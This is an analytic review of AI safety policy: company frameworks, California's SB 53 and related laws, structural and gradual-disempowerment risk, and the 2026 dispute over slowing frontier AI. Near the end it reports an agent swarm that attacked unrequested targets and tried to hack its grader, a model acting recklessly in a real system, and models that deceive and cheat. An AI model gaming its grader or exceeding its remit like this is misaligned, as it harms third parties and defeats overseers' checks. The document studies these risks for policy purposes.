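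This view is reasonable for influence campaigns, which may involve thousands of accounts and look harmless in any one conversation. However, monitoring can only catch a campaign after it has begun. The legal category therefore led OpenAI to list manipulation, but a year after dropping it the company still had no manipulation threshold that could delay a release.

Some company safety frameworks also cover discrimination. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, lists unlawful discrimination at scale among the risks it assesses. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Their customers may be part of the reason, since a bank or employer can be taken to court for using a biased model.

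### Several lists at one company

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. A third covers misaligned systems in positions where they could do serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic includes them in the framework it wrote to comply with California law and among the four risks in its June 2026 proposal for binding regulation. The risks a company lists therefore depend partly on the purpose of the document.

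| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that automates AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy (2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Research only | Dropped |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance (2026) | Threshold | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Threshold, mostly exploratory | Listed without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory | Threshold |
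| Anthropic, own policy (July 2026) | Threshold | None | Threshold | Threshold | None |

Changing the wording of a threshold can also change the test. In Anthropic's February 2026 version, a model reached the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this in May to "better track the threat model of concern". To reach the threshold now, the model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Testers who would have measured how much the model helped a team now have to find out whether it can replace one of those specialists.

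Anthropic made a larger change to what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. That promise implied that the problem was a dangerous model at a company without sufficient safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic instead described a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused and the others did not. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

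This new account of the problem leads to different remedies, such as public risk reports and pressure for regulation. It also suits a company that wants to keep selling models, so readers can't tell from the policy alone whether the argument or the commercial interest came first. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

### What the frameworks oblige companies to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the framework commits OpenAI to doing by comparing it with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT. The framework calls for systematic evaluation of some risks in three of these kinds and for research on three more. Evaluation is optional for the other 18, which include discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance on AI.

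Coggins and colleagues also graded the strength of each commitment. They concluded that the framework "requests" some evaluations but "demands" none, because OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or act without it.

Their scheme defines a demand as something nobody can work around, so hardly any voluntary policy could contain one. The count of risks also needs careful interpretation, because it gives environmental damage and mass-casualty weapons equal weight, and OpenAI says it handles less severe harms elsewhere. The finding about the chief executive is more useful, because it means that the person with the most to gain from a release can also overrule the people who advise against it.

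Companies use "safety" more broadly in their other public documents. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied how the language in 75 documents from three major chatbot developers distributes authority and responsibility. The paper found that the companies present risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and as something to manage through constant monitoring, attacks on their own models and gradual release. In these documents, companies, users and governments share responsibility, but it is unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong.

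Suppose a teenager becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The company can point to its guidance for parents, the parents can point to the company's design, and both can ask why the government allowed it. The frameworks would not settle who is responsible, because none of the thresholds in the table above concerns emotional dependence.

De and colleagues argue that this language makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. Their method can show how the documents portray companies, but not whether the documents persuaded any regulator to hold back. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is partial evidence against their argument, because the company asked for regulation that would apply to its own business, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But Anthropic limited the proposed tests to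 biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, which is close to the list it had already chosen for itself. This fits De and colleagues' finding that companies call for regulation selectively.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made voluntary safety frameworks mandatory. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and release a report on each powerful new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

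The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
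- carries out a cyberattack, or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. "Thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, about 40 times California's figure, and "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage is at least 200 times California's figure. But OpenAI's framework doesn't explicitly require the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow harm could qualify if nobody could remedy it.

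The limit matters a good deal when the same total harm is spread over many events. The cases below are imaginary.

| What happens | Total harm | Largest single incident | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a hospital's computers and 51 patients die | 51 deaths | 51 deaths | Yes |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills 51 people in separate conversations | 51 deaths | 1 death | No |
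| The same advice kills 5,100 people | 5,100 deaths | 1 death | No |
| A model acting alone steals $1.1 billion from a bank | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| A model acting alone steals $110 from each of 10 million people | $1.1 billion | $110, if each theft is separate | Probably not |

A court might treat ten million thefts in one night as a single incident, but it would be harder to treat a year of medical advice that way. Even without the single-incident limit, the medical cases would fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Discrimination is even further outside it, since losing a job offer is neither the kind of injury the definition covers nor damage to property.

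The average number of deaths a risk causes does not explain whether California's SB 53 covers it. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a cyberattack will kill 5,000 people. That averages five deaths a year, and the law covers it. Medical advice that is certain to kill 51 people a year, in scattered cases, causes about ten times as many deaths on average but falls outside the law. The law can still be rational, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and spread panic in a way that scattered deaths do not.

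Some parts of the law apply below the threshold. For example, a company must report a loss of control that kills or injures one person. SB 53 partly addresses the criticism from Coggins and colleagues because, as Anthropic explains, companies can face penalties for breaking the commitments in their published frameworks.

Each company still decides what to promise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and OpenAI did the same with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies say their voluntary policies can go beyond what the law requires. If a company puts its stricter promises only in the voluntary document, it may be able to break them without a penalty under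 SB 53.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already tried to pass SB 1047, which covered much the same kind of danger but would have required more of developers. New York's legislators passed their own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
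| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut a model down, and do not release one that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents | Write a safety plan, report incidents, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
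| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on condition of amendments |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He thought the law should consider whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The EU's rules for hiring tools rest on a similar idea, that a system's danger depends on its use.

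But SB 53 also singles out the largest models, and Newsom signed it a year later. The two bills describe the problem in much the same way. They differ mainly in what they require. SB 53 leaves out the ban on risky releases and the shutdown requirement, and mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Framing therefore explains little about why one bill failed and the other passed. SB 53's lighter burden on companies explains it better, as does the advice in favour of transparency from an expert group Newsom convened after the veto.

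Hochul's amendments changed the RAISE Act in a similar way, removing the ban on risky releases and bringing the law close to SB 53. But New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's was in force at the end of 2026.

### Should the threshold be so high?

Companies defend a high threshold mainly as a way to stay focused. OpenAI says it chose one so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles other concerns through its rules for users and research on social effects. A team responsible for stopping a model from helping someone cause a pandemic could easily lose time if it also had to approve every change to the chatbot's tone.

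Another defence is that a narrow law is easier to enforce. Investigators can usually establish that a cyberattack happened and count its victims. If some of a chatbot's users kill themselves, investigators have to work out which of them would have done so anyway. That takes data on many users over a long time, and the company holds most of it.

Enforceability is a better argument for penalties after a disaster than for SB 53's main duty, which is to assess risks in advance. Companies can't measure how often models help to start pandemics if none ever has, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judgement. Deaths linked to chatbots are hard to attribute, but there are cases to study. If the law can require companies to estimate an unprecedented risk, it could also require them to look for harm among their current users.

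The argument about burden is even weaker as a defence of this harm threshold. Anthropic praises SB 53 for exempting smaller companies and letting developers choose their methods. But the exemption comes from the limits on revenue and computing power, so California could lower the harm threshold without extending the law to any more start-ups, although large developers would have more work to do.

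Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises company frameworks for dealing with each hazard separately. He credits them with clear triggers for action inside a company, but finds none for serious psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable users through long contact with a model, or for harms that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. He proposes a public registry in which companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would state in advance how they would respond in such cases. This would help them coordinate, but somebody would still have to decide how much psychological harm counts as an emergency.

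California has partly dealt with slower harms in a separate law. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophe did not stop the legislature from acting on a harm that the definition excludes. But SB 243 regulates companion chatbots as products, and it does not require developers to test, before releasing a new model, whether it will make more people dependent.

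## Proposals that locate the problem in society

Company safety frameworks and California's SB 53 address dangers that come from what a model can do. Some researchers worry instead about what will happen to workers, companies and governments once capable models are common, even if every model works as intended. These researchers propose different remedies because they disagree about how society will respond to AI.

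### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, analysts usually divided the risks of AI into accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, and misuse, such as a faked video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. This risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user.

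Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helps one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to escalate first.

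Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the older categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so policy makers try to restrain a malicious user or improve a careless engineer. In a structural case, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide.

They apply this to Uber's fatal crash in 2018, which Raji and Dobbe later used to criticise the company's management. Although the software failed to identify the woman it hit, the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit, and better software would not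 have removed that pressure.

The crash was both an accident and a structural failure, so the categories are more useful as questions to ask about any harm than as a way to sort harms. Looking at structure doesn't rule out blame, since making Uber pay for the crash would also change its competitors' incentives. But the word "structural" can sound like an excuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion, Rohin Shah comments that it suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

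Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend norms and institutions that change everyone's behaviour together, such as domestic liability rules and agreements between countries. These require a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, ways to monitor them and credible punishments.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a structural risk that could end in catastrophe. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if each AI system does what its operator wants. The argument has six steps:

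1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably content.
3. As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs.
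4. AI also makes it easier to profit from things that are bad for people. A company that makes money from addictive videos could make them more addictive.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to lobby against rules that protect workers.
6. Eventually people cannot obtain resources or affect what happens, and perhaps cannot meet their basic needs.

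| | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and buy most of the products. Pay for labour has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. | Firms replace workers, so people earn less and companies have less reason to make what they want. |
| Culture | Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear along with those communities. | AI systems create and spread ideas, so a harmful ideology can survive without human followers. |
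| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some of them can refuse orders. | AI profits supply the taxes, and machines do much of the policing and administration. |

Kulveit and colleagues use oil-rich states as their main evidence for the argument about government. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. They expect AI revenue to have a similar effect.

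Fixing one loss can make another worse. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, citizens have little to withhold in protest.

Aligning individual models does not solve this problem. An assistant that faithfully helps a manager replace her staff is doing what its operator wants, and so are the assistants at every competing firm. Kulveit and colleagues therefore apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as models, meaning how far either one satisfies what people want. They propose four kinds of intervention:

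- Measure the loss of influence, for example through AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.
- Limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation.
- Strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
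- Study "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps. Each limit gives up some of AI's benefits, so companies will try to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the most powerful. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence. Most of the interventions it proposes rely on governments, which it predicts will become less responsive, so the interventions would have to come early.

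### Would people really lose their influence?

One objection is that people can have political influence without doing economically useful work. Democratic governments pay close attention to pensioners because they vote, and Norway remains a democracy although it earns a great deal from oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still need human workers, soldiers and officials. No government has yet been able to function without them, so neither example shows whether people would keep their influence if governments no longer needed them.

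People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. This is a strong assumption, because people who are losing jobs and influence have good reason to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that no country wants to stop alone. These pressures would make resistance difficult, but would not necessarily make it fail everywhere.

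### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to remain in control of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building a product with it, getting people to use the product, and reorganising work around it, each of which takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

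They also expect more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so. In their view, businesses will not want poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, since a system that took commands too literally would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power, although they think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

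### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain capable models. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They give several reasons:

- A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, so email filters and secure browsers are a better defence than a model that refuses to write it.
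- Defenders need capable models too, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.
- Restricting models to a few approved companies concentrates power, which is one of the harms they fear most.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight Institute essay, gives another reason not to rely on restrictions. Nuclear nonproliferation is somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the essay estimates that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and one cheaper training method could make them all ineffective at once.

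Resilience against biological attacks would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it would include paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is "normal". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson accepts their view on jobs but not on safety, because he thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. They concede that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to attackers, who can use a new model immediately. They also grant that restricting access might help in the short run, and that poorly defended institutions will be "at real risk".

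Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor's most damaging concession is that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a few companies is easier, which is part of its appeal. If officials fail to build resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to resort to restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

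### The evidence of late 2026

The 2025 follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the normal-technology view, because that view predicts slow effects even from fast progress. A fair test is therefore whether AI's effects on work have lagged behind its abilities.

AI's abilities seem to have grown much faster than its effects, at least in ordinary workplaces. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour of skilled human work in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Workplace use was still limited in August 2024, when about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of work hours. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson's 2026 essay pointed to average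 GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. The evidence on work and the economy is older than METR's latest figures, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

Poor reliability may explain some of the lag, since few employers would accept a worker who finishes only half her tasks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has improved more slowly.

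But the averages hide some faster changes. The original essay already noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. The guide said the field was nowhere close to AI that recursively improves itself, but by November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute were warning that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would matter less than people fear, because the main obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals but less so for hacking, where an attacker needs little more than a computer.

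The expectation that companies will weed out badly behaved systems also looks too optimistic. Anthropic released the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5 and corrected its approach only after the model had acted recklessly in a real computer system.

### Why the two proposals lead to different policies

Both proposals reject the idea that making models safe is enough. They differ mainly about speed and about who keeps power.

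| | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly institutions change | Competition may push them to hand decisions to AI faster than regulators can adapt | Over decades, which leaves time to adapt |
| Who ends up with power | Possibly AI systems, or institutions that no person really steers | People and organisations, but perhaps too few of them |
| What to do about AI's role | Limit what it may decide and own | Regulate its use in each industry and keep access to models wide |
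| What has to happen internationally | Countries must act together, or the limits will fail | Cooperation helps, but each country already has reason to prevent accidents at home |

The positions on human oversight are closer than the table suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if people had to approve every AI decision, their approval would usually become a formality or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which cost less.

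Those controls prevent errors, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose bargaining power. Suppose a bank replaces 1,000 loan officers with software and 20 auditors. The bank may make fewer mistakes, and people still control the software, but the 980 people who lost their jobs can no longer pressure the bank by striking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to find other work, as people did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because AI may be able to do the new jobs too.

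The proposals also differ on races in which careless competitors win. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such races were common in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. They think countries have less reason to race, because most of the accidents would happen at home. However, they explicitly exclude military AI, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe found some of their most worrying examples.

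Another objection, made in *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, is that "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that might eventually replace much human work. The authors who proposed the "normal technology" view partly agree. They write in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. They also admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Their view is hard to refute because it is compatible with nearly any rate of technical progress, so they are developing tests to show when AI agents become capable enough to cast doubt on it.

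Policy advisers have started to use these ideas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines global risk through two lenses, one of which it calls "normal technology". In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. However, resilience is an old idea in security policy, and neither publication shows that a government changed its plans.

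### How experts rank structural risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks and one in which they make "pragmatic" efforts.

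| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

"Competitive dynamics" means races in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead. It tied for the highest average severity, so these experts took a structural risk as seriously as the dangers that company frameworks test for. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, concentration of power came second, after weapons and cyberattacks.

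The fall from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics may make races look easier to manage than they are. The second scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort, and getting competitors to do so is the main difficulty in a race. Saeri and colleagues also described the pragmatic measures only briefly, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

The percentages also need careful interpretation, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. This threshold is far higher than California's, but a $100 billion loss is still much less serious than a million deaths. The experts specialise in AI risk and may be more worried than most. The uncertainty ranges for the top risks overlap, and five years is a short period for judging a process that might take decades.

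### Is this still AI safety?

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, research on preventing disempowerment counts as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm. But they exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, a question that disempowerment also raises. The shorter list of harms used in safety science would include hunger that disempowerment eventually caused, but not the loss of influence itself.

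Defining AI safety as "governing everything AI affects" would be too broad, because it would include most of what governments do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes close to this definition when it says that managing gradual loss of control would largely mean managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's socioeconomic needs. Calling a tax on AI revenue a safety measure might draw attention to the tax, but it would not give an AI safety institute the power to collect it.

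Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a narrower definition that still looks beyond the model. They point out that rare errors add up. If each of N independent decisions has a probability p of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is about 63%. The proposal would therefore give AI no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or power grids, and no ability to expand its own powers without outside approval.

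These limits have the advantage that an agency could check them. Shu and Wei also present a theorem that people stay in control if the limits hold, but this nearly follows from the limits, which reserve the decisive powers for people. They recognise that competition will weaken the limits. The limits would also miss much of gradual disempowerment. For example, the bank that replaced its loan officers could rehire any one of them, so no single replacement was irreversible.

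Experts in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For the structural risks, Saeri and colleagues look to competition policy and labour protections rather than companies' safety teams. An AI safety institute could still help by collecting the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues want and passing them to authorities that can act. Otherwise each authority may see only its own part of the problem. For example, a tax office that notices revenue shifting from wages to AI profits has no particular reason to ask how this will affect voters' influence.

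## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

The experts in the Delphi study counted races between companies among the most severe risks from AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies in that race, asked the whole industry to slow down. Rival companies, politicians and two groups of plaintiffs soon took positions, and they disagreed about both what was wrong and what to do.

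| Party | What it treats as the problem | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | A race that no company can usefully leave alone | Outside evaluators, shared limits on speed, a narrow antitrust waiver and talks with China |
| David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump | Companies that ask for favours in return for making their products safe | Companies that slow down by themselves if they need to, and pay for the harm they cause |
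| Brett Guthrie, who chairs a committee of the House of Representatives | Falling behind China | Safeguards that let American companies keep advancing |
| Four paying subscribers | Rivals that agreed to compete less | Damages and an injunction |
| Public Citizen and other nonprofits | Companies that build what they themselves call dangerous | A court order against further development of the most advanced models |

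### Amodei's proposal

Amodei was the first author of the 2016 agenda on accidents, which called for better methods. By 2026 he thought researchers also needed more time to work on them. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The breach did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of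 hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
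3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Companies would keep training models under this plan, but would take long enough to make them safe and let evaluators confirm it. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

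His account of the dangers had changed less than his remedy. He still listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. In an earlier essay he had argued that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would keep going, and his third step still reflects that worry. New capabilities and a serious incident therefore seem to explain his change of mind better than a new definition of safety. Pressure from his own staff may also have contributed. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

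Other companies' leaders quickly supported him. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was considering slowing down.

### Why a race might need an antitrust waiver

Amodei's second step addresses the collective action problem that Anthropic described in its safety policy in February. In an imaginary example of how this works, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers are profits in billions of dollars.

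| A company's choice | Its profit if the rival slows down | Its profit if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 9 | 4 |
| Race, and expect to pay 4 in damages | 5 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing gives a company a better result whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. An agreement would solve their problem, but American law restricts agreements between competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

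Sacks, who leads Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, refused on 13 September. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted product liability to discipline them, and he questioned METR's independence. The next day he said it felt as though the companies were bargaining over a basic duty, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Bloomberg report.

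The last row of the table shows how his alternative could work. Once a company that races expects to pay 4 in damages, slowing down is more profitable in both columns, so nobody needs an agreement. In this example, any expected payment above 3 would be enough.

The disagreement between Amodei and Sacks is partly factual, because they differ on how much a careless company expects to pay in damages. Liability is probably a good deterrent against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It's a weaker deterrent against the hijacked internet Amodei describes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and victims may struggle to prove whose agents did the damage. Amodei later argued for regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone.

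Few antitrust specialists support an exemption for AI companies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether a coordinated slowdown would need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also suggest how to structure safety talks until the federal government provides leadership. Even these critics accept that companies may need to talk to each other about safety.

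### Two lawsuits that use the companies' own words

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for triple damages under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

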